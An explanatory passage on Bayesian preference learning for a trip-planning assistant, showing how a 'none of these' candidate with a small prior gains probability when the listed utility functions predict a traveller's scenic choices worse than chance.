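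The designer can also add a **"none of these" candidate**, which stands for every utility function not on the list. Suppose a traveller loves scenery and prefers a trip that scores (1, 0) to one that scores (4, 3). With a beta of 1, this choice has a probability of 4.7% under the saver, the middle candidate and the speed-lover. Because the probability is the same under all three, an assistant that considers only these candidates doesn't change its beliefs after seeing the choice.

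We can add a "none of these" candidate with a prior of 1% that gives either answer a probability of one half. Each scenic choice multiplies the candidate's odds by 10.5, so its probability is 53% after two such choices and 92% after three. This is the same calculation as for a Bayes factor against a traveller who picks at random.

This candidate becomes more probable only when the others predict worse than chance. It wouldn't detect the careless speed-lover on the question about (3, 0) and (0, 3), because the middle candidate already predicts that the traveller picks at random. It also has no utilities, so the assistant can't include it when averaging utilities to choose a trip. The designer has to decide separately what the assistant should do when this candidate becomes probable. For example, the assistant could show the traveller all the trips and ask what the list of features has missed.
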